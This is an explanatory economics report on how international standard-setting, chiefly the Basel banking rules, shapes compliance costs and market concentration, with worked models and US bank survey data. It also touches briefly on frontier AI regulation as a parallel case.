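# Effects of international standard-setting on compliance costs and market concentration

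## How international standards reach firms, and how their effects are measured

An international standard is a rule or specification that a body with members from many countries has agreed on. Such standards cover bank capital, the layout of company accounts, the dimensions of shipping containers and, more recently, how AI developers manage risk. Supporters expect standards to make firms safer and trade easier. But complying with them costs money, and economists have long asked whether that cost weighs more heavily on small firms than on large ones and so makes markets more concentrated. Banking has one of the longest records on the question, because a single committee has been agreeing on demanding rules for banks in many countries since the 1980s. The same question now arises for the most capable AI models, which a handful of companies build and which governments have begun to regulate.

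Almost no international standard binds a firm until a country writes it into law or a customer requires it.

### From the Basel Committee to a bank

The Basel Committee on Banking Supervision is a forum of central banks and bank supervisors that meets in Basel, Switzerland. The central bank governors of ten large economies founded it at the end of 1974, after the failure of the German bank Herstatt disrupted currency markets. The committee says it now has 45 member institutions from 28 jurisdictions.

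The Basel Committee's *Charter* sets out how the Committee produces its texts. Staff from the member institutions do the technical work in groups. The Committee then publishes a draft and invites written comments from anyone concerned, normally for 90 days. This consultation is compulsory for standards. Members decide by consensus, so a text is adopted only if none of them objects. Major decisions also go to a group of central bank governors and heads of supervision for endorsement.

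At that point the text has no legal force anywhere. Members have only promised to put it into their own law by an agreed date. In the United States three federal agencies do this by issuing regulations, and in the European Union the Parliament and the member governments pass legislation. The national supervisor then enforces the rules by reading the bank's reports and inspecting its books, and it can stop the bank from paying dividends or, as a last resort, close it. Countries outside the Committee often copy the rules too, which is why *Basel Committee on Banking Supervision in the postcrisis international governance*, a chapter on the Committee's legal standing, treats its standards as powerful informal law.

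The Basel Committee checks its members mainly through peer review, in which reviewers compare a country's rules with the agreed text and publish a grade. In December 2025, reviewers graded British rules on stable funding and large exposures "largely compliant", one notch below the top (Crowdfund Insider, *Basel Committee Finds United Kingdom Largely Compliant with Net Stable Funding Ratio*, 2025). A poor grade embarrasses a government but does not change the rules its banks must follow.

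National authorities therefore determine much of what a Basel standard costs, partly by deciding which banks it covers. Under the charter, members are expected to apply the standards to internationally active banks and can choose whether to apply them to others. EU lawmakers apply the rules to nearly all banks, including small local ones, while US agencies have applied the most demanding parts only to large ones. The US version of the latest rules is again for larger banks. The Federal Reserve expected to adopt it by the end of 2026, according to Schroeder (2026) in *Bowman*.

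National authorities also decide how far to go beyond the agreed text, since Basel standards are minimums. *Basel III endgame* (Tran, 2025) describes a 2023 US proposal that would have raised the highest-quality capital of large and complex banks by 16 percent. The banks objected that the agencies had "gold plated" the international agreement, and the regulators later considered halving the average increase. If the banks are right, attributing the whole 16 percent to Basel would overstate the international standard's effect, because US regulators chose part of the increase themselves.

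### What the Basel standards regulate

A bank's capital is the funding, mainly shareholders' money, that can absorb losses before depositors and lenders lose anything. The Committee has issued three main versions of its capital rules. Basel I (1988) covered credit risk, the risk that borrowers fail to repay. It required banks to hold capital equal to at least 8 percent of their risk-weighted assets. A bank calculates these by multiplying each loan or other holding by a risk weight, a percentage that reflects how risky it is, and adding the results. A 1996 amendment added market risk, the risk of losses on traded holdings such as shares and currencies, and the Bundesbank explains that the 8 percent minimum then applied to both kinds of risk together. Basel II (2004) added operational risk, which includes fraud and failed computer systems, and let banks use their own models to measure credit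 risk. It also supplemented the minimum requirement with two further "pillars", public disclosure and a supervisor's review of each bank's capital. The Committee drew up Basel III after the financial crisis of 2007–09 and completed it in 2017. Basel III requires more and better capital, sets a minimum ratio of capital to total assets that ignores risk weights, and requires banks to keep enough cash and stable funding. It also sets stricter requirements for banks whose failure would endanger the whole financial system.

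Two methods of calculating risk weights for credit risk matter for competition between large and small banks. Under the standardised approach, the rulebook sets the weight for each class of loan, often based on an outside agency's credit rating. Under the internal ratings-based (IRB) approach, a bank with its supervisor's explicit approval uses its own estimates of the probability of default, and in some cases also of the size of the loss and the amount outstanding at default (Bank for International Settlements, *Overview of the revised credit risk framework*, 2018).

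A bank that uses its own model to set risk weights can need much less capital than one that uses the standardised weights. At the 8 percent minimum, €100 million of company loans with a standardised risk weight of 100 percent require €8 million of capital. If the bank's own model puts the average weight at 60 percent, the same loans require €4.8 million. Both methods are open to banks in principle, according to the Financial Stability Board's *Consolidated Basel Framework* (2019), but only a bank with the necessary data, staff and approval can use its own model.

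Basel III narrows the gap with an output floor. Once the floor is fully in force, a bank's total risk-weighted assets cannot fall below 72.5 percent of what the standardised approach would give. If the loans in the example were the bank's whole business, its minimum would be €5.8 million instead of €4.8 million. According to the EU legislation that implements Basel III, as published on EU Monitor, most corporate lending in the Union comes from institutions on the IRB approach, and the floor obliges them to apply the standardised approach as well, which adds work because they must now run two calculations instead of one.

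### Standards that begin as voluntary

Most international standards never pass through a committee of public authorities. The International Organization for Standardization (ISO), a private body whose members are national standards institutes, publishes voluntary specifications for subjects ranging from screw threads to quality management. The International Trade Centre's *International standards* states that a voluntary standard is not a technical regulation "unless and until" a regulatory authority refers to it.

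Standards New Zealand's *Regulations and standards* distinguishes two ways for regulators to use a standard in law. A law can make the standard compulsory, or it can name the standard as one acceptable means of meeting a more general duty, so that a firm may do something else if it can show that the alternative works. The second way formally gives firms more freedom, but proving an alternative takes engineers and lawyers, so a small firm may well find it cheaper to follow the published standard even where it fits the business badly.

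Buyers can also make a standard compulsory in practice, without any law. If a carmaker accepts parts only from suppliers with a quality certificate, every firm that wants its orders must meet the standard. Suppliers bear the cost of complying just as they would under a legal requirement, but a government's estimate of the burden of regulation will not include it.

Rules for frontier AI draw on both traditions. Frontier AI means the most capable general-purpose AI models at a given time, though *The Role of AI Safety Institutes in Contributing to International Standards* (2024) limits the term to highly capable models that could have dangerous capabilities. Binding rules now exist in the EU (the AI Act), California (the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act) and New York (the RAISE Act). All three rely in part on a training compute threshold, which is a set number of computing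 operations (FLOP) used to train a model. No international body comparable to the Basel Committee has agreed a text for these laws to implement. ISO and its sister body for electrical standards run a joint committee on AI, whose output is voluntary and has mostly dealt with AI in general. European standards bodies are writing specifications to support the EU act.

### What counts as a compliance cost

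Compliance cost is everything a firm spends or gives up to meet a rule. Governments usually divide it by what the money buys. In environmental law, for example, the filter a factory has to install is a substantive cost because it changes the business itself, while the cost of supplying information to the authorities is administrative (Office of the Prime Minister of Kosovo, 2024). Here, administrative cost means spending on staff, documents, reporting, testing and audits. Some frameworks, including one from APEC, the forum of Pacific Rim economies, count fees to the authorities as a separate item.

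Compliance costs are also either fixed or variable. A fixed cost stays the same, or grows only slowly, as the firm grows, while a variable cost rises with each loan or customer.

| Kind of cost | Example from a bank | Example from an AI developer |
|---|---|---|
| Administrative | Preparing the capital report for the supervisor | Writing a safety plan and paying an outside auditor |
| Substantive | Funding the same loans with more capital | Holding back a finished model until it passes a safety test |
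| Fixed | Building and documenting a credit-risk model | Testing a new model for dangerous capabilities before release |
| Variable | Capital against each further loan | Screening users' requests for misuse |

Administrative costs are often fixed and substantive costs are often variable, but there are exceptions to both. The administrative cost of a report that lists every loan grows with the loan book, while the €5 million of starting capital that EU law generally requires of a new bank is a substantive cost that stays the same whatever the bank's plans.

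The second division, between fixed and variable costs, matters more for competition between large and small firms. If a rule costs a firm a fixed sum *F* plus an amount *v* for each unit it sells, and the firm sells *q* units, the cost per unit is *F*/*q* + *v*. This falls as the firm sells more, because the fixed sum is spread over more units. A fixed cost of €2 million a year equals 10 percent of revenue for a bank with annual revenue of €20 million, but 0.1 percent for a bank with €2 billion.

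Substantive costs are harder to measure. A bank that has to raise €10 million more capital can still lend that money, so its cost is only the difference between the return shareholders expect and the interest lenders would have charged. If those rates are 10 and 4 percent, the extra cost is €600,000 a year before tax, or less if shareholders accept a lower return because the bank is safer. The cost of delaying an AI model is even more uncertain because it depends on sales that never took place.

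Many official estimates avoid the difficulty by leaving out substantive costs. The Standard Cost Model, a method that many governments use, multiplies the hours a task takes by an hourly wage, the number of times a year a firm must do it, and the number of firms. A quarterly report that takes 50 hours at €60 an hour costs each firm €12,000 a year. The Kosovo government states explicitly that the model does not cover substantive costs, and the OECD, a group of mostly rich economies, has issued separate guidance on measuring them. The model also scales up from a typical firm, so it cannot show whether small firms pay proportionately more unless the analyst repeats the exercise for each size of firm.

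### Measuring concentration

Market concentration is the extent to which a few firms hold a market's sales. Economists commonly measure it with the Herfindahl-Hirschman index (HHI), the sum of the squares of all firms' percentage market shares. A monopoly has an HHI of 100² = 10,000, and a market with *N* equal firms has an HHI of 10,000/*N*. With nine equal firms, the HHI is about 1,111. If two leave and the other seven divide the market equally, it rises to about 1,429.

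Squaring gives large firms extra weight. Suppose that one of nine firms has 52 percent of the market and the other eight have 6 percent each. The index is then 2,704 + 288 = 2,992, even though there are nine firms, as in the first case. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, the US antitrust agencies consider a market highly concentrated when the index is above 1,800.

Measured concentration also depends on how the analyst defines the market's geographic boundaries. A country with nine banks of equal size may have towns with only two, and a small business that borrows locally can choose only between those two.

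A rise in the index from 1,111 to 1,429 does not show that anyone is worse off. Two firms may have closed because a rival offered a better product at a lower price, in which case customers gained from the change that raised the index. To establish harm, a researcher needs further evidence, such as higher loan rates, worse service, or borrowers who cannot get loans. Even then, the researcher must also weigh the harm against whatever the rule achieved, such as fewer bank failures.

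A rise in the index also does not show that a rule caused it. The United States had more than 14,000 commercial banks in the mid-1980s, and the number was already falling when the Committee released Basel I in July 1988. Bank failures contributed to the decline, as did decisions by the states, and later Congress, to lift limits on branches and interstate banking. A simple before-and-after comparison would wrongly attribute all of the later decline to Basel I. The index can also stay flat while a rule keeps out newcomers, because it does not count firms that never opened.

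Researchers usually address this with a comparison group. Suppose the HHI rises by 318 points in a market under a new rule and by 200 points over the same years in a similar market without it. The estimated effect of the rule is the difference, 118 points. This estimate depends on the assumption that the HHI would have changed by the same amount in both markets without the rule.

International standards allow such comparisons because countries adopt them at different times. According to the Basel Committee, the final Basel III rules on credit risk were in effect in around 80 percent of member jurisdictions at the end of September 2025, and those on market risk in nearly 40 percent. But governments do not choose these dates at random. Tran describes large EU banks pressing to delay the market-risk rules because Britain and the United States were late. The countries that wait may therefore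 be the ones where large banks have the most to lose, or the most influence.

The date from which to measure compliance costs is uncertain. Bautzer and Wilkes (2026), in *One thing missing from US Basel III proposal*, report that risk teams struggle to get resources for the work until their own country sets a deadline. A study that measures costs from the date the Basel Committee agrees a text will therefore include years in which many banks had spent little, and will tend to understate what the rule costs a bank in a normal year.

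## Economic models of when a common rule favours large firms

A fixed compliance cost takes a larger share of a small firm's revenue, but it does not necessarily make a market more concentrated. Small firms may earn enough to absorb the cost, or the rule may impose extra costs on large firms. Economic models identify the conditions that determine the outcome, but their results depend on heavily simplified assumptions.

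### Fixed costs and the number of firms

The simplest model assumes identical firms that all sell the same product. In a Cournot market, named after a nineteenth-century French economist, each firm decides how much to produce, taking its rivals' output as given, and the price then settles where buyers take the whole amount. Suppose the price is *a* − *bQ*, where *Q* is total output. Each unit costs *c* to make, and each firm also pays a fixed sum *F* to be in the market at all. With *n* firms, each does best by producing (*a* − *c*)/(*b*(*n* + 1)) units, and the price exceeds *c* by (*a* − *c*)/(*n* + 1). Multiplying the two and subtracting the fixed cost gives the profit per firm:

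(*a* − *c*)² / (*b*(*n* + 1)²) − *F*

Firms enter as long as the next one can at least break even. If *a* − *c* = 100, *b* = 1 and *F* = 90, nine firms each earn 100 before the fixed cost and 10 after it. A tenth firm would reduce each firm's earnings before the fixed cost to 82.6, less than the fixed cost of 90, so it stays out.

If a rule raises the fixed cost by 1 percent, to 90.9, all nine firms stay. They could absorb a rise of up to 11 percent. If the rule raises it by 50 percent, to 135, two firms leave and the market becomes more concentrated. With eight firms, each would earn only 123.5 before the fixed cost, too little to cover it. With seven, each would earn 156.3.

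The result therefore depends on the ratio of the compliance cost to the fixed cost that firms already bear. A rule that costs €1 million a year could close most of the workshops in a trade that is cheap to enter, but leave the number of carmakers, or of companies training frontier AI models, unchanged. The direction of the effect does not depend on the straight-line demand curve. Corchón and Fradera prove in *Comparative statics in Cournot free entry equilibrium*, using a much more general Cournot model, that a higher fixed cost never increases the number of firms or total output, and never reduces the output of each remaining firm. The number of firms and total output may stay the same, as with the 1 percent rise.

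Variable compliance costs work differently. Suppose the rule costs each firm 5 per unit sold and adds nothing to the fixed cost. The total bill per firm is slightly higher than under the 50 percent rise in the fixed cost, yet nobody leaves:

| | No rule | Fixed cost of 45 per firm | Variable cost of 5 per unit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compliance cost per firm | 0 | 45 | 47.5 |
| Number of firms | 9 | 7 | 9 |
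| HHI | 1,111 | 1,429 | 1,111 |
| Price above original unit cost | 10 | 12.5 | 14.5 |
| Profit per firm | 10 | 21.3 | 0.3 |

Firms pass 4.5 of the 5 on to customers, so they can still just cover their fixed costs. Customers pay more than they would under the fixed cost, but concentration has not changed, so a study that measured only the HHI would miss most of the rule's effect.

In the table, each of the seven surviving firms earns about twice as much profit as before, because the market can support seven firms but not quite eight. An established firm that expects to survive could therefore welcome the rule. However, this gain is sensitive to the size of the cost increase. If the fixed cost had risen by exactly 11 percent, all nine firms would have stayed and earned no profit.

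Having fewer firms is not always bad for the economy as a whole. Mankiw and Whinston (1986), in *Free entry and social inefficiency*, point out that a new firm takes some of its sales from existing ones. Its owners gain from those sales, but society gains little from them and has to pay another set of fixed costs. They calculate that in the linear Cournot market, seven firms enter when three would be best, and twenty-six enter when eight would be best. In the example with *F* = 90, the best number is four. Cutting the number of firms from nine to seven by itself raises the combined gains of buyers and sellers by about 152, since it removes two sets of fixed costs. The seven remaining firms' compliance costs total 315, so the rule still causes a net loss of about 163 before counting its benefits.

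This argument is weakest where firms sell different products. Mankiw and Whinston show that if buyers value variety, a new firm brings benefits that it cannot capture in its price, so a free market can end up with too few firms. A local bank that lends to businesses no large bank understands may be an example.

A model can show which firms a standard drives out only if the firms differ. In *Quality Heterogeneity and Misallocation*, Macedoni and Weinberger (2019) let firms differ in product quality, with better firms selling more. A stricter product standard removes the smallest, lowest-quality firms, and their sales go to larger ones. In the model, welfare rises at first because low-quality firms had been producing too much and high-quality firms too little. It falls once the standard is so strict that the loss of variety outweighs that gain. The model assumes, however, that larger firms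 make better products. If some small firms are good but young, the cost of compliance removes them too.

### Raising rivals' costs

A large firm can gain from a rule that costs it money if the rule costs its rivals enough. *Raising Rivals' Costs* (Salop and Scheffman, 1983) models this idea with one dominant firm and a "fringe" of competitors too small to affect the price. Each fringe firm increases its output until its marginal cost, the cost of producing one more unit, reaches the price. The dominant firm sets the price knowing this and serves the remaining buyers.

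When a rule raises the fringe's marginal cost, the fringe supplies less at any given price, so the dominant firm can sell its usual quantity at a higher price. The dominant firm is sure to gain if, at its original output, the price rises by more than its average cost does. It may gain more by changing its output.

Suppose buyers want 100 − *p* units at price *p*. The fringe's marginal cost starts at 20 and rises by 1 with every unit, so it supplies *p* − 20. The dominant firm can make any quantity at 20 a unit. It maximises its profit at a price of 40, where it sells 40 units, the fringe sells 20, and its profit is 800. Now a rule adds 10 to the fringe's cost of every unit and a fixed 120 to the dominant firm's total costs. If the dominant firm kept selling 40 units, its price would rise by 5, to 45, and its average cost by only 3. Its most profitable choice is to sell 45 units at 42.5. Its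 profit then rises to 892.5 and its market share from 67 to 78 percent, and buyers pay 2.5 more per unit.

The fringe's costs rise by 10, but the price at the original output rises by only 5 because some buyers give up the product as it gets more expensive. In general, the price increase equals the rise in the fringe's marginal cost multiplied by *s*/(*s* + *d*), where *s* is the number of units the fringe adds when the price rises by one and *d* is the number that buyers cut. If buyers cannot do without the product, *d* is zero and the price rises by the full 10. If they can easily switch to something else, the dominant firm gains almost nothing. A costly rule is therefore most attractive to a dominant firm when customers have few alternatives.

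The formula uses the fringe's marginal cost, which a fixed compliance cost does not change. For example, an annual audit fee that is the same for every firm does not change the most profitable output of a small firm that stays in the market. The dominant firm therefore gains from a fixed cost only if it makes small firms close or keeps new ones out. The extent of either effect again depends on the ratio of the compliance cost to existing fixed costs.

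Salop and Scheffman developed the model for antitrust law, where the usual worry was a firm selling at a loss to bankrupt its rivals. They argue that raising rivals' costs is a more believable threat, because the large firm does not have to lose money first and the rivals do not have to close. One of their examples is the *Pennington* case, a dispute in the US coal industry. According to the economist Oliver Williamson, an industry-wide wage agreement raised costs more for small, labour-intensive mines than for large mechanised ones. Another example is mandatory product standards, which may exclude rivals at almost no cost to the leading firm.

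The fuller version of the model in *Cost-Raising Strategies* (Salop and Scheffman, 1986) assumes that the dominant firm can set the strictness of the rule directly. No bank has that power over a Basel standard, although banks lobby the authorities that agree it. The condition for a gain still applies, because it depends on the costs the rule creates and not on who asked for it.

Salop and Scheffman show that raising small firms' costs can also raise their profits. If buyers hardly react to the price and the rule raises small firms' marginal cost by more than their average cost, the price increase more than covers their added costs. Small firms' support for a rule therefore does not rule out higher prices for buyers.

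### A choice between two methods

Basel II let banks choose between the standardised approach and the IRB approach, an option that neither model includes. Hakenes and Schnabel (2005), in *Bank Size and Risk-Taking under Basel II*, analyse how that choice affects competition between large and small banks.

In the model, one large bank has a branch in every town, and each town has one small bank. The banks compete for deposits but not for loans, on the grounds that large and small banks tend to serve different borrowers. Capital costs more than deposits. Under the standardised approach, every bank must fund the same share of its assets with capital, whatever the risk. Under the IRB approach, the share is lower for safe lending and higher for risky lending, but the bank must pay a fixed cost for the rating system. The Basel II text took 51 paragraphs to list the conditions for using the IRB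 approach, so a substantial fixed cost is a reasonable assumption.

Each bank can make safe or risky loans, and the interest it pays depositors affects which it prefers. Suppose a bank has lent 100. Safe loans repay 106 for certain, while risky loans repay 107 nine times in ten and otherwise nothing, so the risky loans are worth much less on average. If the bank owes its depositors 95, the owners keep 11 with safe loans and an average of 10.8 with risky ones, so they choose the safe loans. If the bank owes 99, they keep 7 with safe loans and an average of 7.2 with risky ones, so they choose the risky loans. They prefer the risky loans in this case because the depositors bear most of the loss if the loans fail.

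A bank therefore takes the risky option if its deposit rate exceeds a critical level. Depositors understand this and demand extra interest from any bank that offers more than the critical rate. A bank that wants to remain safe, and to have depositors treat it as safe, cannot exceed that rate. Capital requirements raise the critical rate because a bank with more capital owes less to depositors. The IRB approach raises it further by requiring less capital for safe lending and more for risky lending.

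Small banks may gain if every bank must use the IRB approach. In the model, they pay depositors more than the large bank does because they have fewer customers of their own and need to attract others. As competition increases, they reach the critical rate first and cannot go above it, while the large bank can still raise its rate. The IRB approach lifts this limit, and the small banks win back some deposits. They gain only in a middle range of competition. Market shares don't change if competition is weaker, and if all banks have already reached the limit, the IRB approach only lets them bid against each other, so they all earn less. The gain also disappears if the rating system costs a small bank more than the extra deposits bring in.

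When the approach is optional, there is a range of fixed costs at which only the large bank adopts it, because the large bank can spread the cost over deposits from every town and a small bank over deposits from only one. The large bank's capital requirement for safe loans then falls, so each euro it collects becomes more profitable and it raises its deposit rate. The small banks have to raise their rates in response, although their own capital requirement has not changed. If they go on lending as before, they lose deposits and profit. But competition may instead push them past the critical rate and into risky lending. They then raise their rates sharply and win deposits from the large bank, but their profits still fall. Because the large bank was already lending safely, total risk in the banking system rises, even though the rule was meant to reduce it.

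The formulas in Hakenes and Schnabel also show roughly how large the advantage is. In the earlier example of company loans, capital requirements are 8 and 4.8 percent under the two approaches. If shareholders expect 6 percentage points more than the loans earn, the large bank's advantage is about 0.22 percentage points on each euro of deposits. Where competition is weak, the large bank raises its deposit rate by two-thirds of that, about 0.15 points, and the small banks raise theirs by one-third. The remaining gap of 0.07 points is small, so market shares will change much only if depositors switch banks readily. Basel III's output floor would reduce the advantage to about 0.15 points.

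Hakenes and Schnabel acknowledge the assumptions their result depends on. Banks in their model hold exactly the required capital, while real banks usually hold more. The banks can choose between only two levels of risk, so the large bank cannot offset the small banks' gambling by becoming safer. If banks competed for borrowers, and the borrowers decided how much risk to take, the finding on risk could reverse. The model also predicts that the large bank gains market share as long as the small banks do not switch to risky lending. This prediction is more robust because it requires only that a bank can pay a fixed cost to lower its marginal cost. Researchers later tested it on German banks.

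In a competing model, even the gain in market share is conditional. Feess and Hege (2004), in *The Basel II Accord*, study two banks, one of which can invest in a rating system that separates safe borrowers from risky ones. If that bank uses the system to pick safe borrowers, the regulator lowers its capital requirement and it grows, while the other bank is left with a riskier pool of customers. But the bank could also use its better information to make risky loans and report them as safe. When that temptation is strong, the regulator has to restrict the bank's lending so much that the bank may lose market share after paying for the system. Large banks' advantage from the IRB approach therefore depends partly on whether supervisors trust their models.

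Small banks could also share the fixed cost. Hakenes and Schnabel think joint rating systems, built on pooled loan data, are the easiest remedy to implement, provided that supervisors accept them and bank secrecy laws allow banks to exchange the data. If ten banks shared one system, each would pay about a tenth of the cost, and banks' choice between the two approaches might no longer depend on their size.

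### When a common rule helps smaller firms

Supporters of international standards often argue that one rule is cheaper than many. Suppose a firm sells in five countries and spends 20 a year to meet each country's rule, for a total of 100. If all five countries instead accepted a stricter international rule that costs 30 a year to meet, the firm would save 70. A firm that sells only at home would pay 10 more. The immediate saving therefore goes to firms that already sell abroad, which tend to be larger.

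Smaller firms benefit when the common rule opens markets they had stayed out of. A firm that could earn 15 a year in each of four foreign countries will not enter any of them if complying with each country's rule costs 20 a year. Under a common rule, complying at home lets it enter all four and earn 60 more a year, while the stricter rule costs it an extra 10.

The effect on concentration depends on how the market is defined. In the Cournot example, suppose each of the five countries starts with nine purely national firms, and national compliance accounts for 20 of each firm's fixed cost of 90. Under the common rule, a firm active in all five countries spends only 6 per country on compliance, so its fixed cost per country drops to 76 and each country has room for ten such firms. A purely national firm now has a fixed cost of 100 and cannot survive against them. Buyers in each country can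 then choose among ten firms instead of nine, and the national HHI falls from 1,111 to 1,000. But the same ten firms serve every country, replacing 45 national ones, so the HHI for the five countries together rises from 222 to 1,000. The national figure matters more to a customer comparing offers, while the combined figure matters more to a government worried about the failure of any single supplier.

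All of this requires countries to accept the same proof of compliance and add no requirements of their own. Macedoni and Weinberger (2024), in *International Spillovers of Quality Regulations*, show how regulation creates a fixed cost for each country a firm sells to. For example, Italian producers who want to sell prosciutto in the United States have to fly in American inspectors. In the paper's trade data, countries with more product rules receive goods from fewer exporters, but the average exporter does not sell less there, which is the pattern a fixed cost per country would produce.

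Some evidence suggests that overlapping rules hurt small firms in particular, though it comes from agencies within one country. Kalmenovitz, Lowry and Volkova (2025), in *Regulatory Fragmentation*, measure how much several US federal agencies regulate the same subject. They find that overlap raises firms' costs, deters new firms and makes small firms more likely to leave. Contradictions between agencies matter more than repetition. If the same is true between countries, an international standard would help most where national rules conflict, and less where they only require the same report twice.

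A common rule avoids duplication, but it may suit some countries badly. In Macedoni and Weinberger's model, the best joint policy for Chile and Ecuador is to adopt stricter standards than either would choose alone, but to keep those standards different.

A standard can also help a small firm by assuring buyers of its quality. Ganslandt and Markusen, in *Standards and Related Regulations in International Trade*, note that standards raise exporters' costs but may also certify quality and safety to consumers. Certification matters most when buyers cannot judge a product before they pay. Macedoni (2021), in *Asymmetric Information, Quality, and Regulations*, models such a market, in which high-quality firms leave and only low-quality ones survive.

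Suppose a good product is worth 100 to buyers and costs 80 to make, a poor one is worth 40, and half of all unknown sellers are good. Buyers will pay an unknown seller at most 70, so a good newcomer cannot cover its costs, while an established firm with a reputation can charge 100. A trusted certificate lets the newcomer charge 100 as well. If the certificate costs 10,000 a year, a good newcomer profits from it by selling more than 500 units a year. The certificate is worth little to the established firm, which buyers already trust.

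A good firm that sells fewer than 500 units is still shut out, and if the certificate is compulsory, it has to close. *Do Standards Improve the Quality of Traded Products?* (Disdier, Gaigné and Herghelegiu, 2018) similarly finds that when buyers cannot observe quality, compulsory standards remove low-quality firms and some high-quality ones, so the overall effect on quality could be positive or negative. Certification therefore favours small firms only if the test separates good products from bad and its fixed cost is low relative to their sales.

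Finally, supervisors may be stricter with large firms, either because the rule requires it, as Basel III does for banks whose failure would endanger the financial system, or because inspectors spend their time where the risk is greatest. In the dominant-firm example, suppose the rule costs the dominant firm 5 per unit and the fringe nothing. The dominant firm's share falls from 67 to 61 percent, and the price rises to 42.5. The price rose to the same level when the rule fell mainly on the fringe and the dominant firm's share went up to 78 percent, so a price increase after a new rule does not show which firms the rule favoured.

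The large firm loses market share only if the extra cost grows with its sales and exceeds what it saves by spreading fixed costs. A single extra report for the supervisor would not be enough. The designation can also help the firm if lenders conclude that the government would rescue it and so charge it less interest.

### Predictions that data could test

Several of these mechanisms raise the HHI, so the index alone cannot tell them apart. They differ in what should happen to particular firms.

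| Mechanism | What the data should show | What would count against it |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed compliance cost | More exit and less entry where the cost is large relative to existing fixed costs | Similar exit where the cost is trivial |
| Raising rivals' costs | Higher prices and higher profits for the largest firm | A fall in the largest firm's profits |
| Optional IRB approach | Adopters gain share, unless other banks switch to riskier lending | No change in shares or risk despite a wide gap in capital requirements |
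| One rule instead of several | Small firms start to export | Only existing exporters gain |
| Certification | Unknown firms gain more sales than well-known ones | Well-known firms gain as much |
| Tougher supervision of large firms | Large firms' cost per unit rises more than small firms' | Large firms grow faster once supervised |

A small firm that cannot afford a compliance department can exit by selling itself to a firm that already has one. A study that counted only failures would miss such exits. Fich, Griffin and Kalmenovitz (2023), in *Regulatory Burden and M&A Activity*, find that as federal regulation of their business increased, small US firms became more likely to sell, particularly to buyers subject to many of the same rules, and large US firms spent more on acquisitions.

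The timing of exit is harder to predict. In the entry model, a firm can avoid the fixed cost by leaving, but an existing firm has already paid for its premises and systems and cannot recover most of that money. It may stay open for years after a rule makes entry unattractive, and leave only when its equipment needs replacing. A costly rule may therefore reduce the number of new firms first and the number of existing firms later.

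## What surveys and payroll data show about compliance spending by firm size

Economic models can show why a fixed compliance cost hurts small firms, but not how much of the cost is fixed in practice. To find out, researchers have either asked firms what they spend or used the occupations a firm employs to estimate how much of its payroll goes to regulatory work. The results conflict. In surveys of US banks, the smallest banks spend the largest share of their budgets on compliance. In payroll data for the whole US economy, firms with about 500 employees spend the largest share of payroll on regulatory work, and the smallest firms spend the smallest share.

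### What banks report

The Conference of State Bank Supervisors (CSBS), an association of US state banking regulators, runs an annual survey of community banks, which are mostly small, local lenders. The CSBS asks them what share of their spending in five categories goes on compliance. In *Do Banking Regulations Disproportionately Impact Smaller Community Banks?* (2025), Siems, the CSBS's chief economist, matched the answers from 2015 to 2024 to the banks' financial reports. Between 370 and 606 banks answered each year. Siems ranked each year's banks by assets and compared the smallest quarter with the largest.

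The table gives the lowest and highest yearly averages, as a percentage of spending in each category.

| Category | Smallest quarter of banks | Largest quarter of banks | Years with a significant gap (5 percent level) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Personnel | 11.0–15.5 | 5.6–9.6 | 10 of 10 |
| Data processing | 16.5–22.4 | 10.1–14.0 | 10 of 10 |
| Accounting and auditing | 41.2–49.9 | 25.7–39.9 | 9 of 10 |
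| Consulting | 49.2–63.7 | 18.8–30.3 | 10 of 10 |
| Legal | 16.8–31.1 | 13.7–20.8 | 1 of 10 |

Siems used a t-test to judge whether a gap could be due to chance. The test compares the difference between two averages with the spread of answers inside each group. He tested only whether the share was higher at small banks (a one-tailed test), which halves the p-value, the probability of seeing so large a gap if the two groups did not differ. This choice makes little difference here. The highest p-value for personnel in any year was 0.0058, and doubling it gives only about 1 percent.

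A t-test cannot correct for bankers who misjudge or exaggerate their costs. Siems and Ross acknowledge in *Too Small to Scale* that one banker may count as "compliance" what another counts as "operations". Only 9.0 to 12.4 percent of US banks responded each year, and those with the strongest complaints may have been the most likely to reply. These problems distort the gap between small and larger banks only if they affect small banks more. They might, because regulators usually offer relief to small banks, which gives those banks more reason to report high figures. The answers on legal spending are some evidence against widespread exaggeration. Bankers who inflated all their answers would have inflated these too, yet the gap in legal spending was below 4 percentage points in nine of the ten years.

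The comparison also does not separate a bank's size from its line of business. Loans for agricultural production averaged 50 to 79 percent of capital in the smallest quarter of banks, against 10 to 24 percent in the largest quarter. If farm loans involve more paperwork per dollar, part of the gap in compliance spending is due to small banks' heavier farm lending rather than their size.

The Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis's *Scale Matters* (2016) uses compliance costs that 469 banks reported for 2014. Banks with less than $100 million in assets spent an average of $163,800 on compliance, or 8.7 percent of their non-interest expenses (all running costs apart from interest). Banks with $1 billion to $10 billion in assets spent an average of $1.8 million, or 2.9 percent. The gap between small and large banks was widest in consulting, but consulting and legal fees were the two smallest of the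 five spending categories. Personnel made up more than 60 percent of compliance spending.

These figures imply non-interest expenses of about $1.9 million for the average bank in the smaller group and $62 million in the larger. The larger banks' total expenses are thus about 33 times as high, but their compliance costs are only 11 times as high, so compliance costs are partly fixed and partly variable. Both averages fit a fixed cost of about $113,000 a year plus 2.7 percent of non-interest expenses. Two averages can't test this formula, because any two would fit one like it, but they suggest that Siems goes too far in describing compliance as a fixed cost.

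On this estimate, the fixed part is 6 percent of the smaller bank's non-interest expenses and 0.2 percent of the larger bank's. The share would be only slightly lower at a bank ten times larger than that, so most of the disadvantage disappears well before a bank becomes large by national standards. For a bank with $80 million in assets that earns 0.9 percent on them, a typical return for the smallest quarter in Siems's data, the fixed part equals about a sixth of annual profit, which would not by itself close a healthy bank.

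The St. Louis Fed repeated the exercise in 2018 with answers from nearly 1,100 banks, covering 2014 to 2016. Cocheo's *Reg burden hits small hardest* reports that compliance averaged 7.2 percent of non-interest expenses, with almost 10 percent for banks with less than $100 million in assets and 5 percent for those with $1 billion to $10 billion. The smallest banks' share was twice that of the largest, down from three times previously. CSBS's *Smaller banks have greater compliance burden, according to St. Louis Fed Report* shows that the yearly average rose from 5.5 percent in 2014 to just over 8 percent in 2015, then fell to 7.7 percent in 2016. New mortgage rules may explain some of the increase, but so may changes in which banks answered and how they counted compliance costs. The finding that smaller banks report higher shares is therefore more reliable than any single percentage.

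Larger community banks seem to meet the same compliance standard as smaller ones at a lower relative cost. The St. Louis Fed checked whether they spend less because they comply less well, using supervisors' confidential ratings of how well each bank's managers control its risks and follow the law. Ratings did not get worse as banks got larger, and the proportion of banks with top ratings tended to rise. The 2018 study also found no consistent relationship between spending and ratings among banks of similar size.

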